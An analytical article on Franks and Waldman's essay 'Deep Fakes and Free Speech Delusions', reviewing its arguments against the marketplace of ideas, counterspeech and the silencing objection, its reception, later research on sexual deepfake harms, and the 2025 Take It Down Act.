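# Franks and Waldman's "Deep Fakes and Free Speech Delusions": the argument and its reception

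## What does the essay argue, and how was it received?

*Sex, Lies, and Videotape: Deep Fakes and Free Speech Delusions* (2019) is a seven-page essay in the *Maryland Law Review* by the American law professors Mary Anne Franks and Ari Ezra Waldman. Franks and Waldman use deepfakes, especially pornographic ones, to attack three reasons civil libertarians give for tolerating harmful speech: truth wins when ideas compete freely, the best answer to bad speech is more speech, and laws against speech end up silencing minorities. They call these beliefs delusions and conclude that a government that leaves harmful deepfakes alone has taken a side.

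A deepfake is an audio recording, image or video made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", a branch of machine learning, with "fake". It goes back to a Reddit user who began putting celebrities' faces onto performers in pornographic films in 2017. Pornography remained the main use, and a 2019 study cited in Kirkpatrick's *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) found that 96% of deepfake videos online were nonconsensual pornography. When Franks and Waldman wrote, the newest technique was the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces a fake, another judges how convincing it is, and they repeat this until the result looks real (Schroeder, *Free Expression Rationales and the Problem of Deepfakes*, 2020). Free software and YouTube tutorials already let people who could not program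 make deepfakes. Today's image generators require even less skill. Goodyear's *Dignity and Deepfakes* reports that middle-school pupils have used them to make realistic nudes of their classmates.

A sexual deepfake shows an identifiable person, without their consent, as nude or engaged in a sexual act. Nonconsensual pornography is an older, related practice in which someone discloses private sexual images of a person who did not agree to it. Many people call this "revenge porn", a label Franks has criticised because the wrong is the invasion of privacy, whatever the motive. These images are real, whereas a deepfake shows something that never happened. Franks and Waldman nevertheless class the two together, and nearly all the figures they cite about who suffers come from research on real images.

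### The authors and the symposium

In 2019 Franks taught at the University of Miami and was president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit organisation that campaigns against nonconsensual pornography. She and the privacy scholar Danielle Citron had published the article "Criminalizing Revenge Porn" in 2014. Waldman taught at New York Law School and was founding director of its Innovation Center for Law and Technology. He had studied nonconsensual pornography among gay men who used dating apps, and in 2018 he had written about fake news and the marketplace of ideas. Much of the essay condenses arguments that one or the other had made at length elsewhere.

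The essay came out of a one-day symposium on deepfakes that the Maryland Law Review (2019) held on 1 February 2019 with funding from Microsoft. Its student editors chose the topic after hearing about the work of Citron, then at Maryland, and Robert Chesney of the University of Texas. Chesney and Citron (2018) had posted *Deep Fakes*, the first long assessment of the technology's causes and consequences, online in July 2018, and the *California Law Review* published it in October 2019. They feared for elections and national security as well as for individuals, warned that the marketplace of ideas "already suffers from truth decay", and surveyed responses from criminal penalties and lawsuits to economic sanctions and covert action. They were not optimistic about the ordinary legal remedies. A victim might sue for defamation or emotional distress, but, as a reviewer for the online journal Jotwell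 noted, often nobody can identify the person who made the fake or bring them to court.

Citron, who gave the keynote, called the law "a modest and blunt tool", according to the University of Maryland's *Legal Scholars Dive into Implications of Deep Fakes* (2019). She and Chesney favoured changing section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, so that platforms would have to earn that immunity. Three panels followed, on privacy, on intellectual property and free expression, and on national security. Franks and Waldman sat on the privacy panel and then wrote their essay on free speech. It came out in the symposium issue alongside a foreword, Chesney and Citron's *21st Century-Style Truth Decay* (2019), which introduces deepfakes as a challenge to privacy, civil liberties, national security and civic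 trust.

### The ideas under attack

The habits of thought that Franks and Waldman attack are largely American. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. It restrains only public authorities, so a social media company can delete a deepfake under its own rules, while a state that punishes someone for posting one must be ready to justify its law in court. The text contains no exceptions, and the Supreme Court has recognised only a few categories of speech that fall outside it. Schroeder contrasts this with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lists permitted limits, including public safety and the protection of morals.

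The marketplace of ideas is the theory that truth tends to prevail when ideas compete without government interference. The metaphor comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in his 1919 dissent in *Abrams v. United States* that the best test of truth is the power of a thought "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Franks and Waldman quote the line. But Holmes did not believe that truth was guaranteed to win. Schroeder points out that he called absolute truth a "mirage", and that later justices, chiefly from the 1960s on, combined his metaphor with the more optimistic idea, found in John Milton, that truth defeats falsehood in an open fight. Legal scholars had criticized that combination for decades before deepfakes existed. C. Edwin Baker, for example, asked why anyone should expect truth to be even "the usual winner".

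Counterspeech means answering harmful or false speech with more speech instead of legal penalties. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic statement of the idea in *Whitney v. California* (1927), writing that "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence", on the condition that there is time to expose the falsehood through discussion. Franks and Waldman attribute to civil libertarians the stronger view that counterspeech is always the better remedy. A follower of Brandeis could agree with much of what they say about a fake nude that spreads through a school in an afternoon and still support counterspeech where there is time for it.

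### Three delusions and three answers

Franks and Waldman set out the three claims in their opening paragraph and answer each in one sentence in the next. One claim is that the marketplace of ideas leads to truth, and they reply that deepfakes erode the public's ability to tell true from false. Another is that counterspeech works, and they reply that deepfakes inflict a dignitary harm, meaning an injury to a person's standing, autonomy or self-respect, which "cannot be challenged or corrected by responsive expression". The third is that regulation will silence minorities, and they reply that failing to regulate deepfake pornography undermines the free speech of vulnerable groups more than efforts to regulate it do.

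Franks and Waldman describe the deepfake as deliberately deceptive speech, which contributes nothing to a search for truth. They argue that corrections can backfire, citing research on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge a statement truer after meeting it repeatedly. On counterspeech, they liken a deepfake to the publication of a real nude photograph, a home address or a person's sexual orientation, none of which argument can undo. The comparison is inexact because those disclosures are all true, whereas the victim of a deepfake can at least say that it is false, though saying so may not help. On silencing, they take up one argument from history and another from unequal power, and add that people will start to censor themselves if they know that any photograph of them can be used against them.

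These answers differ in scope. The point about truth covers any convincing deepfake, including a fabricated speech by a politician. The points about dignity and silencing are mainly about sexual deepfakes, though Franks and Waldman also imagine fake videos of racial minorities committing crimes. Someone could therefore accept their case against counterspeech as a remedy for sexual deepfakes and still think the marketplace of ideas copes tolerably well with fake videos of politicians.

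Franks and Waldman conclude that doing nothing is itself a choice. They argue that declining to regulate leaves power where it already lies, and that majorities online use that power to harass minorities into silence. The essay opens with Desmond Tutu's remark about neutrality in situations of injustice and returns to the idea at the end, saying that when fraudulent and unanswerable speech dominates, "failing to act means siding with the oppressor". They also call reflexive resistance to regulation a conservative position, even when progressives hold it. This argument is effective against anyone who assumes that inaction is neutral and so needs no defence. It has less force against a civil libertarian who has thought about the matter and expects a new law to leave minorities worse off, because that is already a defence of inaction.

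The essay's main text names no living defender of the civil libertarian position. In the footnotes, Franks and Waldman cite Anthony Lewis and Nadine Strossen, whose 2018 book *Hate* argues for resisting hateful speech with free speech instead of censorship. But their source for the claim about the marketplace is a critic of it, and their source for the statement that civil libertarians regard revenge porn as one of the harms a free society has to accept is an article by Waldman.

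### What the essay leaves out

The essay is only seven pages long, and Franks and Waldman do not propose a statute. They insist that legislators could write "well-crafted policies that criminalize revenge porn or harmful deep fakes", but they do not describe one. They cite Supreme Court decisions as history or as the source of a metaphor, and do not apply a constitutional test. They do not mention *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 case in which the Court struck down a federal law against false claims to military honours, although Schroeder considers it the most relevant precedent on falsity for deepfakes. They also do not mention Section 230, which Citron discussed at the symposium.

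Franks and Waldman never define which deepfakes should be illegal, which is the more serious gap in their argument. Their definition of a deepfake covers any audio or visual material digitally manipulated to make a person appear to say or do something they did not. That includes the 2018 BuzzFeed video in which the director Jordan Peele made Barack Obama seem to insult Donald Trump, as a warning about such videos, and the clips that insert Nicolas Cage into films he was never in. Franks and Waldman would presumably want these to stay legal and use the word "harmful" to exclude them, but they do not explain what it means.

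Other writers have tried to distinguish between kinds of deepfakes. The philosopher Alex Barber (2023), in *Freedom of expression meets deepfakes*, separates covert deepfakes, whose makers hide the fakery, from overt ones, whose makers expect the audience to notice. Franks and Waldman's phrase "deliberately deceptive speech" fits only the covert kind, yet plenty of sexual deepfakes circulate among people who know they are fake. Schroeder, who focuses on political deepfakes, would allow a law to cover a clip only if it falsely attributes words or acts to someone in order to harm that person politically or to manipulate public debate, contains a false statement of fact, and threatens democratic discourse. The last condition is vague, as he partly admits, but a legislator could start from his list, and Franks and Waldman offer no equivalent for sexual deepfakes.

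### Who cited it, and for what

A search found no published rebuttal of the essay. This is weak evidence that readers agreed with it, because Franks and Waldman proposed no bill for anyone to oppose and mentioned their opponents only in footnotes.

Some later writers on the same subject do not cite the essay. Schroeder, in an article on deepfakes and the marketplace of ideas, cites Chesney and Citron's foreword from the same issue but not Franks and Waldman, perhaps because he sets aside injuries to individuals to concentrate on injuries to society. Barber cites another piece from the symposium, by Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, but not this one, although he makes a similar complaint. He writes that John Stuart Mill's defence of free debate took too little account of power, so that what looks like a free market of ideas may let only powerful groups advocate loudly for themselves. But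 he draws a calmer conclusion than Franks and Waldman do, because he thinks the likely measures against deepfakes raise no new problems for free expression beyond those familiar from the treatment of fraud, defamation and harassment.

Goodyear draws on the essay far more than any other work examined here. He teaches at New York Law School, where Waldman taught in 2019, and he thanks both Franks and Waldman among the many people who discussed or commented on his drafts. Much of the time he cites them on harm, for the claims that deepfake pornography is akin to revenge porn, that it reduces victims to sexual objects, and that it causes distress, humiliation and damage to reputation. This support is second-hand, because Franks and Waldman did no research of their own on victims of deepfakes. For distress, humiliation and reputational injury, they cited an article by Franks on the reform of revenge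 porn law and Citron's 2014 book on online harassment, which came out three years before the word "deepfake" existed. Goodyear's footnotes therefore lead back to work on other kinds of abuse rather than to evidence about deepfakes in particular.

Goodyear also adopts some of Franks and Waldman's reasoning. In his discussion of the First Amendment, he quotes with approval their verdict that the traditional claims for free speech "cannot be sustained in the digital age", and he twice uses their point that deepfakes are not ideas that people can counter with better ones. He counts them among scholars who have "proposed greater deepfake regulation", which fairly describes the essay's general position, but the specific proposal is his own. He would revive the right of publicity, a person's legal claim to control the use of their name and likeness, and use it to make platforms remove deepfakes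 after being notified of them. He is also more careful about the Constitution than Franks and Waldman are in this essay. He expects that a deepfake law that ignored the First Amendment would probably fail, and he wants courts to keep weighing parody, commentary and news reporting against the injury to the person shown.

Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, lists the essay among seventeen works that attribute the wrong of deepfakes to the harm they do or the interests they set back. He names it again in a shorter list on moral harms, such as exploitation and damage to reputation, but leaves it out of his list on epistemic harms, which give people false beliefs or deprive them of recordings they can trust. This classification is odd, because Franks and Waldman open their case with the public's ability to tell truth from falsehood. Kirkpatrick then objects, without singling out the essay, that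 harm-based accounts cannot explain what is wrong with making a sexual deepfake that nobody else will ever see.

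## Do sexual deepfakes cause harm that counterspeech cannot repair?

Franks and Waldman cite *Hate*, by Nadine Strossen, as a source for the belief in counterspeech. Strossen is a law professor who led the American Civil Liberties Union from 1991 to 2008. Her idea of counterspeech includes rebutting a bigot, educating the audience and showing the targets that other people are on their side. She would let the state punish speech that directly causes specific, imminent and serious harm, so her position is narrower than the belief that counterspeech is "always" best. Her main subject is hateful opinion, which people can argue with.

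Franks and Waldman make two arguments against this tradition. The first is that truth does not recover from deliberate deception, because false content drowns it out and corrections often backfire. If they are right, the search for truth gives no reason to leave deepfakes alone. The second is about counterspeech, which works by setting a better idea against a worse one. A realistic sexual fake is a picture of someone's body, and they see "no real way to speak back" to it.

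Franks and Waldman call sexual deepfakes "unanswerable", which could mean either that nobody will believe the victim's denial because the fake looks real, or that a denial does not help even if everybody believes it, because the harm comes from people having seen the images. They do not separate these claims. Psychologists can test whether audiences believe a denial, but whether a believed denial repairs the harm depends on what the harm is.

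### The evidence of harm

Franks and Waldman cite three main figures to show who is harmed. A 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the organisation Franks led, found that women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be victims. In 2015, a blogger collected 28 days of posts from one revenge porn site and found that 378 of the 396 showed women. The research institute Data & Society reported in 2016 that lesbian, gay and bisexual people were more than seven times as likely as heterosexuals to face threats of exposure.

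All three figures come from research on real images, and they measure how often people become targets, not how much they suffer. Yet Franks and Waldman cite the same two footnotes for their claim that women and racial and sexual minorities "suffer more severe consequences". Neither footnote reports a finding about severity or race.

Researchers have since asked about fakes directly, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. Of these, 8.0% reported that someone had digitally altered their face or body to show them nude or in a sexual way, which would include crude photo editing. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) reported on "deepfake pornography" in particular. Only 2.2% of respondents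 said they were victims, also from a sample of more than 16,000 people in ten countries. An older survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom found a rate of more than 14%, but it counted any digital alteration and included threats. The 2.2% figure is probably closest to what Franks and Waldman had in mind. That is still about one adult in 45, and the tools have become easier to use since.

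The survey results also complicate the essay's picture of the victims. Men reported altered or fabricated sexual images more often than women (9.4% versus 6.6%). In a survey of perpetrators described in PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, participants more often reported sharing sexual deepfakes of men (56%) than of women (41%). The pattern is very different on public websites, where 99% of pornographic deepfakes used women's faces, according to a 2019 count cited in Benn's *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* (2025).

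Part of the explanation may be that surveys count what friends send one another in private. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed a man who had made sexual fakes of his male friends for stag parties and had some printed on T-shirts.

Umbach and colleagues found that female victims were about 1.7 times as likely as male victims to say their mental health had suffered, and twice as likely to report that the perpetrator abused them in other ways. Overall, 61.4% of victims reported at least one harm. But these figures cover every kind of image abuse in the survey, including secret filming and the theft of real photographs, so they cannot show whether a fake hurts more or less than a real image. Eaton et al. (2025) list depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and job loss among the effects of image-based sexual abuse, the broader term researchers use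 for these practices. Much of that research also concerns unedited images.

Flynn and colleagues believe they are the first to publish peer-reviewed interviews with both victims and perpetrators of sexual deepfakes. In June 2024 they spoke to 15 victims and 10 perpetrators in Australia. A recruitment company found the participants, so the sample cannot show how common any experience is. One woman learned at work that someone had opened an account in her name, linked to a supposed page on the subscription site OnlyFans. It mixed her own photographs with pictures of her face on another woman's naked body. A man angry about a break-up sent fakes of his former partner, who was also his employee, to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to one that included her adult daughter. Three victims went to the police, who took no action. They told one woman to delete the photo and another to change her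 phone number.

The article is mostly about what perpetrators did and why, so it is better evidence that people use sexual deepfakes to humiliate and control others than of how long the damage lasts. The case for serious harm therefore still relies on research on real images, as it did in 2019, although there is now much less doubt that sexual deepfakes target ordinary people as well as celebrities.

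### Do corrections backfire?

Franks and Waldman write that corrections often backfire because of the illusory truth effect. This part of their argument relies heavily on two psychology experiments.

In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues gave students 60 plausible statements and asked how sure they were that each was true. They repeated this twice, at two-week intervals, mixing some of the original statements with new ones. The students grew more confident in the repeated statements, whether true or false, but their confidence in new statements did not change. Franks and Waldman summarise this experiment as showing that people are swayed by the first version of a story they hear, but it tested the effect of repetition.

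Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repeating false statements made them seem truer, even to people who knew the right answer. The statements contradicted common knowledge, for example that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots.

Neither team tested a correction. A correction backfires when it leaves people believing the falsehood more than they would have without it. The illusory truth effect could in principle cause this, if a correction repeats the false claim and readers later remember the claim but forget the denial. To show that this happens, a researcher has to compare people who saw a correction with people who did not. Franks and Waldman conflate the illusory truth effect with backfire. Another of their footnotes cites a more relevant source, a 2007 review by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues on the difficulty of correcting false beliefs, but they use it to support a claim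 about memory.

Later research mostly describes a milder problem, the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on false information after a clear correction, though less than before. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found this pattern in two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a politician as the driver. A warning that the video was likely a deepfake made people less inclined to think the politician guilty, but they still thought him guiltier than a control group who had never seen the video did. In the second experiment, the warning combined with a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions removed only about half of the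 video's effect.

In one of three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), participants watched a deepfake of a local official confessing to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 among those who got no warning and 0.62 among those who had read beforehand that this video was a deepfake. It was −0.29 in a control group, for whom background noise drowned out the confession. Across the three experiments, about half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty.

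The same experiment gives some support to Franks and Waldman's fear that deepfakes make it harder for the public to know what is true. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also made viewers less willing to believe a real video, lowering the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49. People who learn to distrust fakes may therefore distrust genuine recordings too.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to the experience of sexual deepfake victims. The people and events were fictional, which may have confused participants about what counted as evidence, and none of the videos were sexual. The warnings were also prominent and came before the video, while a real victim usually has to respond after people have seen the images. But evidence about politicians supports the same conclusion. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes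 a study in which manipulated clips reduced support for candidates even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not undo all of the damage.

Franks and Waldman claim that corrections backfire, when it would have been enough to say that corrections help but leave some of the damage in place. This weaker claim has better support, and the remaining damage is still serious for someone whose colleagues have watched the video. It does leave counterspeech with some value, and a victim who can prove that a video is fake has good reason to say so.

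### One video in three versions

Suppose a sexual video of a teacher reaches the parents at her school. It might be a fake that the sender presents as real, the same fake with a caption saying that AI made it, or a genuine recording that a former partner leaked.

If the sender passes the fake off as real, the argument about truth applies in full. The parents form a false belief about the teacher, and they may struggle to tell that the video is fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a research review, cites work in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their ability. The teacher can deny that the video is real, and many parents will probably believe her, but the experiments on warnings suggest that some doubt will remain.

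A victim's chances of countering a deepfake also depend on how many people she can reach. Torek (2024), in *Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris, AI Falsehoods and the Limits of Counterspeech*, describes Swift's response to fake images suggesting that she had endorsed Donald Trump. Swift endorsed Kamala Harris and wrote that the simplest way to fight misinformation is with the truth. Torek points out that Swift had 284 million Instagram followers and that most people can't reach nearly as many. The kind of fake also matters, because Swift could answer a false endorsement with a real one but had no equivalent reply to the AI-generated nudes of her that had spread earlier in 2024.

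If a caption says that an image is fake, the argument about truth no longer applies, because the caption already gives viewers the information a correction would. One perpetrator whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed thought a fake was harmful when someone passed it off as real to damage a reputation, but harmless when it was "clearly done as a joke". Anyone who objects to deepfakes only because they deceive has to agree with him. Franks and Waldman surely would not, but they describe unanswerable speech as a fraudulent image that viewers can barely tell from a real one, and that description does not fit an image labeled as fake.

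Franks and Waldman's claim about dignity applies even when a fake is labelled, and philosophers have developed it further than they did. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe "virtual domination", in which the maker turns a real person into a digital toy who performs whatever sexual acts he wants. Benn objects on grounds of consent. She argues that agreeing to have sex is not agreeing to be filmed, because making a sexual image of someone requires separate permission, and she thinks the same requirement applies to a fake in which the person is identifiable. A label doesn't meet that requirement, because telling viewers that the image is fake doesn't secure the depicted person's consent.

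An argument based on truth would favor the leaked recording, because the video is accurate and the teacher could contradict it only by lying. The argument that counterspeech cannot repair the harm is strongest here, because there is no error to correct. Franks and Waldman's comparisons with true disclosures, such as a published home address, apply to this case. The obvious complaint about the recording is invasion of privacy, but Benn argues that privacy does not fully explain what is wrong with a fake. Lack of consent is the objection that applies to all three versions of the video.

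Counterspeech in Strossen's broad sense can do some good in each of them. Parents could refuse to pass the video on, tell others to delete it and make clear that they think no less of the teacher. If a dignitary harm is partly a loss of standing in other people's eyes, other people can restore some of that standing by what they say. Franks and Waldman consider only speech that tries to refute the image, so their claim that responsive expression cannot correct the harm is too absolute. But this support depends on the goodwill of the people who have seen the video, and it cannot make them forget what they saw.

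### When the reply is part of the harm

Counterspeech can also burden the victim. Rini and Cohen argue that a deepfake can hurt a person even if everyone believes her, because it forces her to respond. They call this "illocutionary harm", after the philosophers' term for what a person does in speaking, such as promising or denying. A person suffers it when someone illegitimately compels her to perform a speech act she does not want to perform.

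Rini and Cohen use the example of a political legend, probably untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. Johnson did not expect voters to believe it, but wanted to make the man deny it. With a deepfake, the opponent might face a viral video, comedians' jokes and reporters' hints until he called a press conference. Even if every viewer accepted his denial, Rini and Cohen would say he had been wronged as a speaker, apart from any damage to his reputation or peace of mind.

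The teacher is in a similar position if the parents keep talking. To use the remedy that civil libertarians recommend, she has to discuss a sexual video of herself with people she would never choose to discuss it with. An honest caption may not spare her this if the video spreads widely enough. Rini and Cohen think a fake can put more pressure on someone than a genuine image can, though genuine images can do so too. After a tabloid printed real photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend in 2001, she avoided the subject for years, and respectable publications didn't cover it. They argue that if someone had instead faked a video of her announcing that she was a lesbian, she would have had to confirm or deny it.

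A defender of counterspeech could answer that false rumours have always imposed this burden. Rini and Cohen accept that forged letters and edited videos can do the same, and claim only that deepfakes make it possible for jealous colleagues and bored teenagers. Their most developed examples also involve public figures, who find it harder to stay silent than most people do. Even so, their argument shows that replying can burden the person who replies, which the usual case for counterspeech leaves out.

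### A fake that nobody else sees

All of these harms require an audience. Kirkpatrick bases his objection to harm-based accounts on a case with no audience, taken from the philosopher Carl Öhman. A man uses photographs that a woman has put online to generate a pornographic video of her. By stipulation, nobody else, including her, can ever see the video or learn that it exists. She suffers no distress or damage to her reputation, and she has nothing to deny. Kirkpatrick thinks that the man still wrongs her, just as a trespasser wrongs a homeowner even if he damages nothing.

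Kirkpatrick argues that people have an interest in deciding who may use their face and voice to generate new performances, and that this authority matters for its own sake. He compares a deepfake to a forged cheque. If someone forges your signature to collect money you owe him, the amount is correct, but he has still made a decision that was yours to make. Kirkpatrick also denies that a disclaimer makes a deepfake acceptable, since a forger who admits to the forgery has still committed it. His argument therefore covers the captioned video of the teacher as well as the secret one.

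Kirkpatrick quotes two other philosophers, Story and Jenkins, who find it "not obvious" that a person who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it strictly private does anything inherently wrong. Some readers will see the private fake as only a sexual fantasy aided by technology. Kirkpatrick replies that a deepfake, unlike a fantasy that stays in the mind, takes material from the person herself. But he concedes that the two sides have reached an "intuition stalemate" and addresses his theory to those who already think the act wrong. Some victims of abuse involving real images also regard secrecy as decisive. One Dutch woman told Umbach and colleagues that she saw no problem because the man had kept the footage to himself.

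Counterspeech cannot answer a video that nobody knows about, but on Franks and Waldman's account it is hard to say what harm there would be to repair. They write that pornographic fakes turn people into objects of sexual entertainment "against their will", which describes the secret video well enough. But in the same sentence they tie this to distress, humiliation and damage to reputation, and the woman in Öhman's case suffers none of these. A legislator who wanted to ban making sexual deepfakes privately, as well as distributing them, could argue that private files often leak. To condemn the making in itself, the legislator would need an argument from consent or authority, like Benn's or Kirkpatrick's.

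## Would regulation silence vulnerable speakers or protect them?

Franks and Waldman's third argument is that leaving sexual deepfakes unregulated suppresses more speech than restricting them would. Victims, and people afraid of becoming victims, say less when nothing restrains abusers. But a law can also suppress lawful speech if it frightens speakers or leads platforms to delete too much. The argument depends on the first loss being larger. Franks and Waldman estimate neither loss, though later research and a federal law passed in 2025 give some idea of both.

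### How abuse silences people

People who make deepfakes need photographs, video or recordings of their target, and often take them from what the target has posted. Anyone active in public may therefore be supplying the material for her own abuse. Franks and Waldman think this misuse also erodes the trust that lets people share personal information with lawyers or loved ones. Their evidence that deepfakes silence people is thin. They cite Citron and Franks's 2014 article on revenge porn to support the claim about self-censorship, and support the claim that women are hounded off social media with the example of the feminist writer Jessica Valenti, who took a break from it after a threat against her daughter.

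The case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, was already available as a better example. A pornographic deepfake of her began to circulate in April 2018. She had been campaigning for justice after the rape and murder of an eight-year-old Kashmiri girl, and had condemned the governing party's support for the accused. George (2024), in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*, retells the account that Ayyub published that November. People shared the video tens of thousands of times on WhatsApp and Twitter. Strangers asked for her sexual rates, and she ended up in hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations. She wrote that she had since "self-censored quite a bit out of necessity", which also deprived her readers of some of what a prominent critic of the government would otherwise have posted.

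George also cites a master's thesis by Victoria Rousay, who studied 58 survivors of sexual deepfakes and found that all had cut back or censored their presence online. This is strong evidence about those survivors, but it can't show how many other people hold back for fear of becoming victims, and Franks and Waldman's argument also depends on those people.

Whether a law would bring these speakers back is a separate question. In "When Law Frees Us to Speak" (2019), Danielle Citron and Jonathon Penney drew on a survey of about 1,200 American internet users, who were asked how they would react to a law against online harassment. They concluded that such laws may encourage women to express themselves online. This supports the third argument more directly than anything in the essay, but the respondents were predicting their reactions to a hypothetical law about harassment in general, not deepfakes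 specifically.

### Gale and Strossen's warning

For the opposing view, Franks and Waldman cite "The Real ACLU", a 1989 article by Mary Ellen Gale and Nadine Strossen, both leaders of the American Civil Liberties Union. Gale and Strossen were responding to Andrea Dworkin, a feminist writer who had criticised the organisation for supporting the pornography industry. They argued that protecting the speech of a racist or misogynist "secures the same rights for everyone else", including the people he attacks. They reasoned that once courts let officials punish one kind of hated speech, officials can cite that decision to punish other kinds, and dissidents are likely to be among the next targets.

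Strossen raised a related political worry in an article on feminist campaigns against pornography, which described a "(mis)alliance" with conservative advocates of censorship. Campaigners who help write a law do not choose who enforces it.

Gale and Strossen did not think existing freedoms were neutral. In a passage Franks quotes in *Speaking of Women*, her later essay on feminism and free speech, they wondered whether Nazis and pornographers were really "centrists in extremists' clothing" who voiced prejudices the whole country held. Franks complains that they raise this possibility and then drop it. But it could also support their position, because if prejudice is that common, the officials and juries who apply a speech law will share it.

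The warning applies less to a ban on sexual deepfakes than to the broader laws Dworkin wanted. A statute that forbids publishing fake nudes of identifiable people without their consent would be hard for a hostile prosecutor to use against feminist or queer writing. The danger grows if the wording is vague, or if private companies have to decide quickly what the law covers.

### The two replies

Franks and Waldman admit that speech laws have a bad record, citing the Sedition Acts, schools that punished queer students and anti-war protesters, and the censorship of gay literature. They first reply that this history does not make a well-crafted law impossible. They write that refusing to limit harmful speech because past limits hurt minorities is like refusing to criminalise rape because criminal law "has long been used to subjugate women".

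The analogy refutes the claim that nobody could write a good law, but Gale and Strossen can accept it and still say that officials are *likely* to misuse even a well-drafted speech law. People tolerate the risk of misuse in rape law because the crime is grave and banning it forbids nothing of value. Supporters of a ban on sexual deepfakes can try to show the same, but they have to do so for each proposed law, and Franks and Waldman skip that step when they write of "reasonable limitations". Their supporting footnote doesn't help much, because it cites the anthropologist Gayle Rubin on how American laws about sex have discriminated against women and queer people, which is if anything a reason for caution about new ones.

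Franks and Waldman also wrongly say that in *One, Inc. v. Olesen* (1958) the Supreme Court invalidated the Comstock laws, which barred "obscene" material from the mail. The Los Angeles postmaster had refused to carry an issue of *ONE*, a magazine for gay readers, and the lower courts had ruled the issue obscene. The Supreme Court reversed them in a single sentence that cited *Roth v. United States*, its 1957 decision on the definition of obscenity. The ruling left the federal ban on mailing obscene matter in place, and the ban is still law.

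The correct history partly supports both sides. The Court protected the magazine without striking down the statute, which suggests that judges can make a dangerous law safer by reading it narrowly. But officials had chosen to use the law against a gay magazine, and its publishers had to litigate for more than three years.

Civil libertarians say that powerful people will avoid speech laws or rewrite them in their own interest. Franks and Waldman's second reply is that the powerful dominate without regulation too, since online majorities can harass minorities into silence. They are right that inequality alone does not count against regulation, but it does not count in favour either, because a particular law might help either the weaker side or the stronger one.

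Franks takes this reply further in *Speaking of Women*. She argues that only certain people, mainly white men, have ever really had free speech, so guarding existing freedoms mostly protects theirs. She calls the argument from precedent a slippery slope and asks for evidence that restricting Nazis leads to censorship of their critics. She notes that courts already distinguish harsh criticism from defamation and could draw other lines as well.

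Yet she supplies some evidence for the other side. To show that free speech organisations neglect women, she points out that several women who made or publicised #MeToo allegations faced defamation suits. Defamation law is old and its definitions are fairly settled, and people still used it against women who spoke about abuse. A deepfake law might not be used this way, but this is the kind of misuse Gale and Strossen had in mind.

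Her point about consistency is more persuasive. In 2020 the ACLU sued Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and argued that selling people's "faceprints" without consent chilled the speech of vulnerable groups. It had also attacked laws against nonconsensual pornography as restrictions on free speech. If a company can silence people by misusing their faces, so can an abuser who uses a nudification tool to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The ACLU could still object to how a particular law is written or enforced, but it would struggle to deny that private abuse can suppress speech.

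### The Take It Down Act

Congress provided a practical test with the Take It Down Act. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House followed in April despite objections from civil liberties groups, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog. President Trump signed it in May.

The Act's criminal provisions took effect immediately and prohibit knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended to cause harm or caused it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. The Act covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic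 image, so it is open to dispute whether a realistic fake labeled as fake is covered. The Act does not ban making a sexual deepfake and keeping it private.

The other part applies to platforms, which since 19 May 2026 have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, along with known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty, and a violation can cost a company more than $53,000. *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* (Feiner, 2026) reports that the agency's chair wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, before the deadline. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs victims to a complaint site if a platform has not acted after 48 hours.

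Enforcement of the criminal ban started slowly. Feiner reports that the Justice Department counted one conviction in the first year, of an Ohio man who had used sexual deepfakes to harass people. The Act may also have large gaps. Feiner cites a *New York Times* estimate that Grok, the chatbot built into X, shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Some of these images may not be explicit enough for the Act to cover, and it is unclear whether the owner of an AI tool can be criminally liable for what it generates.

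A search found no lawsuit challenging the Act itself. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) mentions the Act as a recent federal law, but the many challenges it analyses are to state laws.

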